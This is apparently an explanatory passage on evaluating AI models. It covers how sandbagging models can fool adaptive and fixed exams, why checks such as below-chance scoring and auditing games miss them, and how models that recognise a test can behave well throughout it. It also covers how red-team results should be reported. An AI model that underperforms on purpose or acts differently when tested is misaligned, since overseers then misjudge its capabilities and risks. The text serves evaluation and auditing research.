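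Suppose a model has an ability of 2 but answers as a model with an ability of −1 would. An adaptive exam gives it easier items after wrong answers, until it passes about half of them. With 16 items of average discrimination, the exam estimates an ability of −1 with a standard error of 0.5, although the true value is six standard errors away. Using 64 items halves the standard error, but the estimate stays at −1. The standard error covers only chance variation in the answers, so a small one does not show that the estimate is close to the model's true ability.

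A model can fool a fixed exam too, but a fixed exam collects more of the surprising answers that the response-pattern check by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues relies on. That check misses most models that change their behaviour on every item, so the researchers use a second check, which estimates a model's ability from 40 items and compares it with an earlier estimate for the same model. The second check needs an honest earlier estimate, which a new model doesn't have.

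Another check, taken from clinical psychology, looks for scores well below chance on a multiple-choice test. Someone who doesn't know the answers should score about as well as someone guessing, so a much lower score suggests that they know the right answers and are avoiding them. But in *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), small language models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding correct answers. A model that lowers its score only to that of a weaker model would also pass this check.

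*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which one team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners trained models to underperform on some tests, and another team tried to tell them apart from ordinary models but couldn't do so reliably. Training the models on a correct example of the task restored the hidden performance, but it sometimes improved the ordinary models too. This kind of training is therefore more useful for measuring what a model can do than for finding out whether it was hiding anything. Because people trained these models to underperform, the experiment doesn't show how often models do so on their own.

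A model may also behave more safely when it recognises a test. Kaur argues that extra tests then add less than they seem to, because recognising the test can change all the results at once. Suppose an unsafe model has a 10% chance of recognising the whole test and behaving well throughout. It will produce a clean result at least 10% of the time, however long the test is. A clean result can therefore cut the odds that the model is this unsafe one, rather than one that never fails, by at most a factor of ten.

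Underperformance on a capability test can make a model look less capable than it is, but not more capable, so a genuine success is still good evidence that the model has the ability. This is a reason to search hard for successes on dangerous tasks instead of relying on an estimate of the point where the model succeeds half the time.

### Matching published results to claims

Published test results often lack the details needed to match them to a claim. Kaur reviewed nine public reports on models released between 2023 and 2025 and found only one result for a yes-or-no measure of harm that included exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the reports included how strongly results on related prompts were correlated.

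Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2 shows why it matters whether a failure rate is measured per prompt or per response. On 4 of 328 prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. If the prompts are independent, the 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, and the testers collected five for each prompt. If each flagged prompt produced between one and five harmful responses and the others produced none, the rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.2%. The report doesn't give the number of harmful responses, which is needed to narrow this range.

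In 2026, METR's software tasks couldn't set an upper limit on the ability of Claude Mythos 5, so they can't support a claim that the model is unable to do some dangerous task of similar difficulty. A developer in that position needs harder tasks or other evidence, such as tests of the safeguards around the model.

GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6. This result supports a claim about how often GPT-5.6 fails against that attacker in the scenarios OpenAI used. It would also support a claim that GPT-5.6 is safer than an earlier model if both faced the same attacks under the same rules. It can't show that no input makes the model fail. GPT-5.6 had also trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so a different attacker might succeed more often.

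Kaur recommends that developers publish the number of independent trials, the number of failures, the attack's success rate on a model known to be unsafe, and the strongest claim the result supports. If a harm is too rare for any affordable test to detect, Kaur recommends that developers say so and name the other evidence they are relying on.
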